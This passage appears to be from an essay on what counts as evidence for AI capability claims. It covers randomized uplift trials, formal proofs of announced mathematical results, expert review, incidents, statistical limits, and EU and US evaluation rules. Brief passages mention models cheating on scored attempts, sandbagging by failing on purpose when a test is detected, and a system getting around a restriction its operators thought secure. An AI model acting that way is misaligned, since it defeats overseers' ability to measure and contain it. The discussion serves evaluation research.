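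When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose actions about as well as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users named one, that ratio means about 47% of the control group did.

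The transcripts show where the conversations went wrong. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the suggested conditions were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better, with 39% of the conditions correct. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

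For comparison, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they couldn't be used to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Replacing the participants with language models playing patients didn't help much. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to real people's.

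Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied laboratory work, which requires manual skill as well as knowledge, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without instruction on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% in the group with models and 6.6% in the group without them.

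Those percentages are 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

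The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so novices with models might do anywhere from about a quarter worse to more than twice as well as those without. This is fairly good evidence against a fivefold uplift in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that there was no uplift. The group with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the group without. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

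Models had already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly because of such scores. The trial partly agrees with the benchmarks, since participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

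### Developers who didn't notice they were slower

Experts should be better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average and supplied 246 real tasks from them. The researchers randomized tasks instead of people. After describing a task, a developer had a 50% chance of being allowed to use AI tools for it.

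Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Machine-learning experts had predicted a cut of 38%, and economists 39%. This is a strong argument for running trials, because neither expert opinion nor the developers' own experience came close to the measured result.

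The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Dubach, a secondary source, reports that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes on tasks it did without help. This is consistent with the trial. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that the same model, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out required tests and documentation. A developer has to finish such work even though an automatic scorer might pass it. These developers also knew their code so well that a model had less to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to work on small or unfamiliar projects.

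METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because people had begun to avoid working without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

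Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Across all ten, it saves 24%. If she keeps the last two out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk doing them without AI, the trial will show a saving of only 10%, even though a fair coin toss decides which of the remaining tasks she does with AI.

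METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects these answers are too high, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR adds that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the extra hours the work takes without it.

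### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. Because participants were the system's targets rather than its users, the researchers compared models with human persuaders instead of measuring uplift.

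| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | Extra shift from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who had time to research the issues and could win cash prizes. The models wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. The result therefore supports a claim about text conversations in which the model can write at any length, but it is weak evidence about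 courtroom debates or advice from a friend.

In the fourth trial, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio is imprecise because the fundraisers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

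Five to ten months after the first three trials, the models' average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. These later figures matter more than the first ones for judging whether AI could swing an election months away.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a possible basis for a standard benchmark, though they don't compare their results with one. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered the figure to 75%. An evaluator could count claims without recruiting listeners. But earlier research found that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action, so a claim count that predicts changes in opinion may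 not predict what people do.

### Why trials and benchmarks disagree

User behaviour is the best-supported explanation for the medical results. Bean and colleagues tested the models alone on the same scenarios that people received, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the gap between the models' results and those of the people using them. Small samples can't explain it either, because each group produced 600 responses and the gap was about 60 percentage points. All three models are now old, but they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could have raised that figure only slightly. A newer model might still do better by asking about missing symptoms. The participants' motivation may matter too, since they were paid £2.25 to play a part and weren't deciding what to do about their own symptoms.

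The biology trial doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. That would make the benchmark a poor guide to what novices can do. But participants who used the models more weren't more successful at cell culture, which could mean that they used the models badly or that the models had little to offer. The models were from mid-2025, and two newer ones came out during the trial. Nine people in total completed the core tasks, so chance could also have hidden a real benefit.

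In the software trial, Becker and colleagues measured how much time a model saves an expert, while the benchmark's time horizon describes what a model can finish alone. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the models' unreliability. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions. METR's later figures suggest that better tools may have removed the slowdown, but the size of the change is hard to estimate because some tasks and developers are missing from the data.

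### The trial as gold standard

Because trials have exposed such gaps, some researchers want AI developers to follow medicine's example. Adam Mahdi, the medical trial's senior author, compares testing AI systems with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines need, and says that standardised tests alone can't show whether such systems are safe for the public (University of Oxford, 2026).

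Medicine's formal rankings of evidence, known as evidence hierarchies, usually place randomized trials, or reviews of several trials, above studies that only observe patients, and put expert opinion near the bottom. The case for this order rests partly on past mistakes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A randomized trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A regular heartbeat was a reasonable thing to measure, as a benchmark score often is, but using these drugs to achieve it didn't help patients survive.

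Economists and governments later adopted trials to test social policies. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think people now trust trials too much. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017), they accept that trials need few assumptions, which helps persuade a distrustful audience. But they argue that this becomes a disadvantage when researchers ignore what they already know.

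One of their objections is that randomization doesn't make the groups equal in any particular trial. In the software trial, for example, the tasks for which developers could use AI turned out to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts from before the coin toss. A simple comparison of average times would have shown a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues got 19% by adjusting for those forecasts, which they could do only because they knew something about each task besides the result of the toss.

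Deaton and Cartwright also argue that it matters whether participants know which group they are in. A drug trial can give the control group a dummy pill, but a developer knows whether she is using AI and may work differently because of it. Averages can also mislead. If a chatbot leads 10 patients in 100 to the right decision and leads another 10 away from it, the average uplift is zero, even though the chatbot changed the outcome for 20 people.

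Defenders of trials can accept most of these criticisms. The margin of error already allows for chance differences between groups, and it shrinks as trials grow. Defenders can add that other kinds of study have the same problems and usually a worse one, because without randomization nobody knows whether the system caused the difference. Prior knowledge can also be wrong, as the experts' forecasts for the software trial were. Deaton later wrote in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that both sides had learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

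The defenders' argument is convincing for claims that a system changed a particular group's average result on a particular task, but it doesn't make the trial a universal standard. A mathematician checking a proof doesn't need a control group. Researchers can't run a realistic trial of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues had to use a harmless stand-in, and they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so anyone who applies their result to a real attacker has to argue that those omissions don't matter.

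### The extrapolator's circle

Deaton and Cartwright emphasise that an estimate applies only to the people in the trial until someone justifies extending it to others. Cartwright often uses class sizes as an example. In a sound randomized trial in Tennessee, pupils learned more in smaller classes, which had enough qualified teachers. California then cut class sizes across the state and saw little of the expected benefit, partly because it didn't have enough qualified teachers for all the new classes.

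The philosopher Daniel Steel called the difficulty behind such cases the extrapolator's circle. To apply a trial's result to a new population, a researcher must know that the two populations are alike in whatever makes the treatment work. But if she knows that much about how the treatment works in the new population, she may already know its effect there and not need the trial. Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that the problem wouldn't arise if populations were all the same, but they usually differ in ways that affect the result.

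A common statistical remedy is to calculate the uplift separately for different types of people and then adjust the proportions. Suppose a medical chatbot brings an uplift of 20 points to people with some medical training and none to anyone else. If half the people in the trial have training, the average uplift is 10 points. For a town where only 10% do, the prediction is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 points.

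This assumes that trained people in the town would benefit as much as trained people in the trial. Running a trial in the town would check this directly, but it would make the first trial unnecessary. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that several recent methods in economics have this circular problem, and suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence to avoid it.

Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the process where the two populations are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but much less readily in mice. To learn which animal was the better guide to humans, toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down and found that humans were more like rats. They didn't first need to know how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

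AI evaluators face the circle each time a developer releases a new model, even if the users stay the same. The medical trial took place in 2024 and was published in 2026, after newer models had replaced the ones it tested. But evaluators can use its transcripts to measure separately how often the model mentioned a relevant condition and how often the user then named one. On average, the old models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, and about a third of users named one, roughly half as many. If a new model mentioned one in 95% of conversations and that ratio stayed the same, about 46% of its users would name a relevant condition, which is no better than the control group did without a model.

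Evaluators could check the first of these figures by recording a few hundred conversations, without a control group. The second is harder to apply to another model, because a model that explains its suggestions more clearly may also change how people choose among them.

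## Proofs, finished work and observed use

A proof known to be correct shows that the model has produced at least one correct proof. People also infer capabilities from other finished work, such as a research paper or a repaired program, and from what systems did when nobody was testing them. How much one such case proves depends on how people in the field can tell success from failure.

### What a proof checker checks

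Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and check each other's by reading them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. A small part of the software, called the kernel, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

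AI systems now help produce proofs too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

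Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. People still have to check that this statement is the problem they meant. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported doing this. But ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* describes a joint statement of 21 November by the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib. They had used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's formal statement with Mathlib's standard definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and found that the statement matched the definition.

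Other problems have no ready-made definition. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had put Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, on a firm mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said in November that they were satisfied, though they didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof. The computer could check the logic, but only people who knew the subject could judge whether it had checked the right statement.

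A formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the code is good evidence that the model found a solution, but it doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

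### Two problems out of 68

A verified proof is about the best possible evidence that a system has succeeded at least once, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce successes and not failures. The announcements also often omit how many attempts the company made, what they cost and how much people helped.

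Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a set of problems in advance so that they could calculate the share each model solved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

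A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or about 3%, and the other four models solved none. Bloom chose the conjectures by his own judgement, so the 3% describes this list and not open problems in general. Even if he had chosen them at random, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%.

A 3% score also does not mean that Astra has a 3% chance of solving each problem. In further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, it solved five of the 68 at least once.

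| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra seems to solve problem 74 almost every time, and its six solutions used three distinct arguments. It never solved most of the other problems. Hundreds of attempts will probably solve a problem if each has a 1% chance of success, but not if the chance is practically zero. A buyer who read "3%" as the chance of success on every problem would therefore spend too much on repeated attempts at the hard ones.

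The failures are harder to interpret than the successes because a model may find a correct argument and then reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The written proof could cite a deep theorem, but the Lean version had to prove that theorem from scratch because Lean's library, Mathlib, didn't contain it.

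By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Anyone who concluded in September that AI couldn't solve any of the remaining 63 would have been wrong within weeks.

### The 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, which makes extensive human guidance less likely.

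OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so this time a success rate can be calculated, though it depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and a complete Lean proof for 42%.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
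| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Some results in the last row may solve only part of the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

The results without a Lean proof have the same standing as any other unreviewed paper. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

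Mathematicians haven't checked all 722 studies, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 from his own specialism and, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. The 42% verified across the whole release may therefore be a poor guide to the share verified in a particular field.

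Checking has been slow since then. At the end of November, the share with a Lean proof was still about 42%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

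Publishing those failures would also help address another doubt. Some mathematicians suspect the model itself came up with some of the questions, because they are so specific, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did. If it did, the 9.3% partly reflects the model's choice of questions, and its rate on questions mathematicians had already asked could be quite different.

### True results and open credit

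A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but not that it could solve open problems.

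More often, a result is new but draws on other people's ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so borrowing ideas doesn't make the results worthless. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to known methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a significant new idea.

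Credit is also unclear when a person and a model work together. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The proof is excellent evidence of what a leading mathematician can do with Claude, but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because nobody has reported whether Claude would have chosen that approach.

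Researchers in the empirical sciences have no equivalent of Lean to settle even whether a result is true. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions). *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years and says it had shared its findings with Claude.

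Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzymes work as described, but not who had the idea. If Claude found the system in raw data, it can do something that few biologists can. If it mainly developed what the Copenhagen group had told it, the discovery supports the more modest claim that it can help researchers who are already close to an answer. Deciding between these would require dated records of what the group told Claude and what Claude proposed before and after. Researchers could also give the model the raw data without the group's findings and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

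### Work that experts have to judge

In many fields, people have to judge whether a piece of work is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, with a similar outcome.

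The rejections are informative because a benchmark of programming skill would have given the agents credit for the engineering. But there were only two, and a system that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The original authors know the questions best, but they may prefer their own way of answering them. It would help to have other experts judge the AI and human studies together, without knowing which were which.

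The First Proof project tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians who had solved them but never published the solutions. In the second round, the organisers ran four systems, and thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission got a passing grade. Adamczewski and Bloom, who describe the project, note that the referees also considered novelty, clarity and citations, which Lean can't assess. However, the referees' judgements are subjective, and someone has to organise a new review for each new system.

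### Tests, maintainers and clients

In software, automatic tests can show that a program gives the right output in certain cases, but they usually can't show that other programmers will be able to understand and maintain the code. In a 2026 study, METR asked some maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review AI-written repairs that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some good human repairs.

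If that proportion held for a model that passed 80% of the tests, maintainers would accept its repairs for about 40% of the problems. The agents in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The agents studied also had no chance to revise their work in response to criticism, whereas a maintainer would usually ask a human contributor to do so. The study is therefore better evidence of how well passing the tests predicts acceptance than of what an agent could achieve with feedback.

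Two collections of paid work from 2025 show how much results can depend on what judges are asked. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief. Professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, video and game design. Its judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In the first results, the best AI agent succeeded in six projects, or 2.5%.

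Both scores are for systems of the same period, so progress in AI can't explain the difference, though models have improved since then. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are generally longer and involve more kinds of files, and one serious fault can make a whole project unacceptable. GDPval is more informative for an employer who wants first drafts for a professional to correct, and the Remote Labor Index for a client who wants to send a brief and receive a finished video.

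### Output and use

Researchers can also observe people who already use AI at work. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues linked AI use to 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but some of these proposals may be poor. If projects accepted 80% of them before and accept only 50% now, the number of accepted changes would have risen by about 31% (2.09 × 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 1.31).

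Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. People may still need as long as before to review and test the code, which would limit how many more programs they finish. Or developers may be using AI to write programs that few other people want.

Downloads are an imperfect measure too, because a company's internal software may have none and users have limited time to try new programs. Still, downloads are closer than the amount of code to what most employers would mean by "a software engineer's work". Someone who cited only the 180% would be presenting a claim about typing code as a claim about the job.

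Such studies cover real work over long periods, which is difficult in a randomized trial, but the developers who take up AI may have had more to do anyway.

### Incidents

Sometimes a system does something in the real world that nobody planned, such as getting around a restriction that its operators considered secure. If the records show that it did so without help, the incident proves the capability exists under conditions more realistic than any test. Such evidence is especially useful for capabilities that a system doesn't display when evaluators ask for them.

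An incident doesn't establish how often such events happen, because usually nobody knows how many opportunities there were. One event in 1,000 runs and one event in 10 million look the same in a news report. People also miss some incidents, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. Evaluators can estimate a rate by recreating the circumstances and running the system many times, but they have to show that their version resembles the real situation closely enough.

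### Which check supports which claim

The next table applies these checks to the four forms of capability claim.

| Check | At least once | Reliably | Better than another | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, if the statement is the right one | Only if someone reports every attempt on a fixed set | Only on the same problems and budget | No, since the budget or the translation may be the obstacle |
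| Expert review | Yes, if it is clear what the system contributed | Only with many cases | Yes, if reviewers don't know who did the work | No |
| Automatic tests | Yes, for what the tests cover | Yes, for similar tasks | Yes, under equal conditions | Only for the tools and settings tried |
| Acceptance by maintainers or clients | Yes | Yes, for similar work | Only if they judge both | No, since feedback might help |
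| Data on output and use | Only for people using the system | For average output, not for quality | Only if the groups are comparable | No |
| Incident | Yes, if records show it acted without help | No | No | No |

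## What regulators, reviewers and developers accept as evidence

A regulator who has found a suitable check still has to decide how much evidence to require. Many philosophers think the right amount depends on what happens if the conclusion is wrong, although requiring the same level of proof for every capability claim would be the simplest policy.

### The cost of a mistake

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He thought this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

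Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to restrict a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Restricting a harmless model costs A, and releasing a dangerous one costs B. Restriction has the lower expected cost if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

A / (A + B).

If restricting a safe model is as harmful as releasing a dangerous one, the decision-maker should restrict the model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%. The same formula works for a film recommender, but the harms are different, so it doesn't set one level of proof for every case.

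Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is attractive because an evaluator often doesn't know who will use her results. A software company and a national security agency may both read her report on a model's hacking ability, and no single threshold suits them both. If she reports a probability of 3%, each can compare it with its own threshold.

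Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and that accepting it also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that being fairly confident of something isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists take similar risks long before they have a probability to report. She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about how to classify the same liver slides. Counting borderline cases as cancer raises the risk of exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing it.

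AI evaluators make such choices too. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If METR had published only one figure, readers couldn't have worked out the estimate under a different scoring rule. Publishing several versions of an estimate preserves much of Jeffrey's proposal, but it works only when there are few enough choices to list.

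### Sixty failures in a row

The cost of a mistake is often highest when someone claims that a system can't do something dangerous, and this is also the hardest form of claim to support. Suppose a model attempts a task in 60 independent runs and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

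The choice of confidence level is a choice about inductive risk. At 99% confidence, the same 60 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 7.4%. More runs without a success lower this limit. At 95% confidence, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

The limit applies only to the tasks tested. Suppose the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either solves a task almost every time or never does. The evaluator then has only six observations to support a claim about other tasks of the same kind. Even if she chose the six at random, the model might solve up to 39% of the others (1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39).

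It also applies only to the effort tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, and no number of extra runs with the old settings would have shown that this was possible. A model might even fail on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to conclude "it can't" from "it failed 60 times" has to argue that no relevant user would try harder or use better tools, and that the model was trying.

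### What the European rules share across domains

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Companies sign the code voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

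Some requirements are the same for every risk. A full assessment must use evaluations that are as accurate as possible in the test setting (internal validity), a suitable guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and reproducible by others. Companies must also use state-of-the-art elicitation to bring out the most a model can do. They must match both the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools it is likely to have in use, and they must minimise the risk of sandbagging. These rules are a direct response to the problem with the 60 failures.

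How companies meet the requirements depends on the risk. According to the glossary, validity may be shown in different ways for different risks and methods. Under the chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluation teams need expertise in the risk they assess, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. The suggested methods include benchmarks, studies of human uplift, simulations, and attempts to make the model misbehave.

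Even the shared rule on elicitation takes different forms in practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' public reports with that rule. One way to follow the rule is to let a model do more computing during a test. The institute's examples are flexible limits on text length in cyber evaluations and five attempts in some weapons-related evaluations.

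The chapter sets no common level of proof. Each company defines its own measurable risk tiers, mainly by capability, and adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. A company can estimate a risk as a probability and a sum of money, or as "moderate". Rudner would probably approve of the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. But if one company writes "moderate" and another writes "2–5%", a regulator can't tell whether they accepted the same risk.

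Companies must also report the conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An outsider can check the samples for wrongly scored answers that an average score would hide. Five samples are too few to estimate how common such errors are, though the regulator can ask for more. An error affecting 10% of answers would be absent from all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

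Benchmark scores do carry legal weight in one part of the chapter. A company can skip external evaluation of a new model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on general and risk-specific benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

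This is a sensible use of benchmarks because it only requires comparing two models, but the tests must be able to detect a difference. If both models score zero on a test that is too hard, or 99% on one that is too easy, the new model could be considerably more capable and still satisfy the rule on scores. The older model can also be one that was on the market before the chapter appeared, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the full assessment.

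### American guidance on benchmarks

US guidance is narrower. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on tests that run and score automatically. Its voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. NIST accepts that such tests can't meet every objective, but thinks they may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It also asked the public when benchmarks are more or less useful than other methods, so it evidently doesn't consider that question settled.

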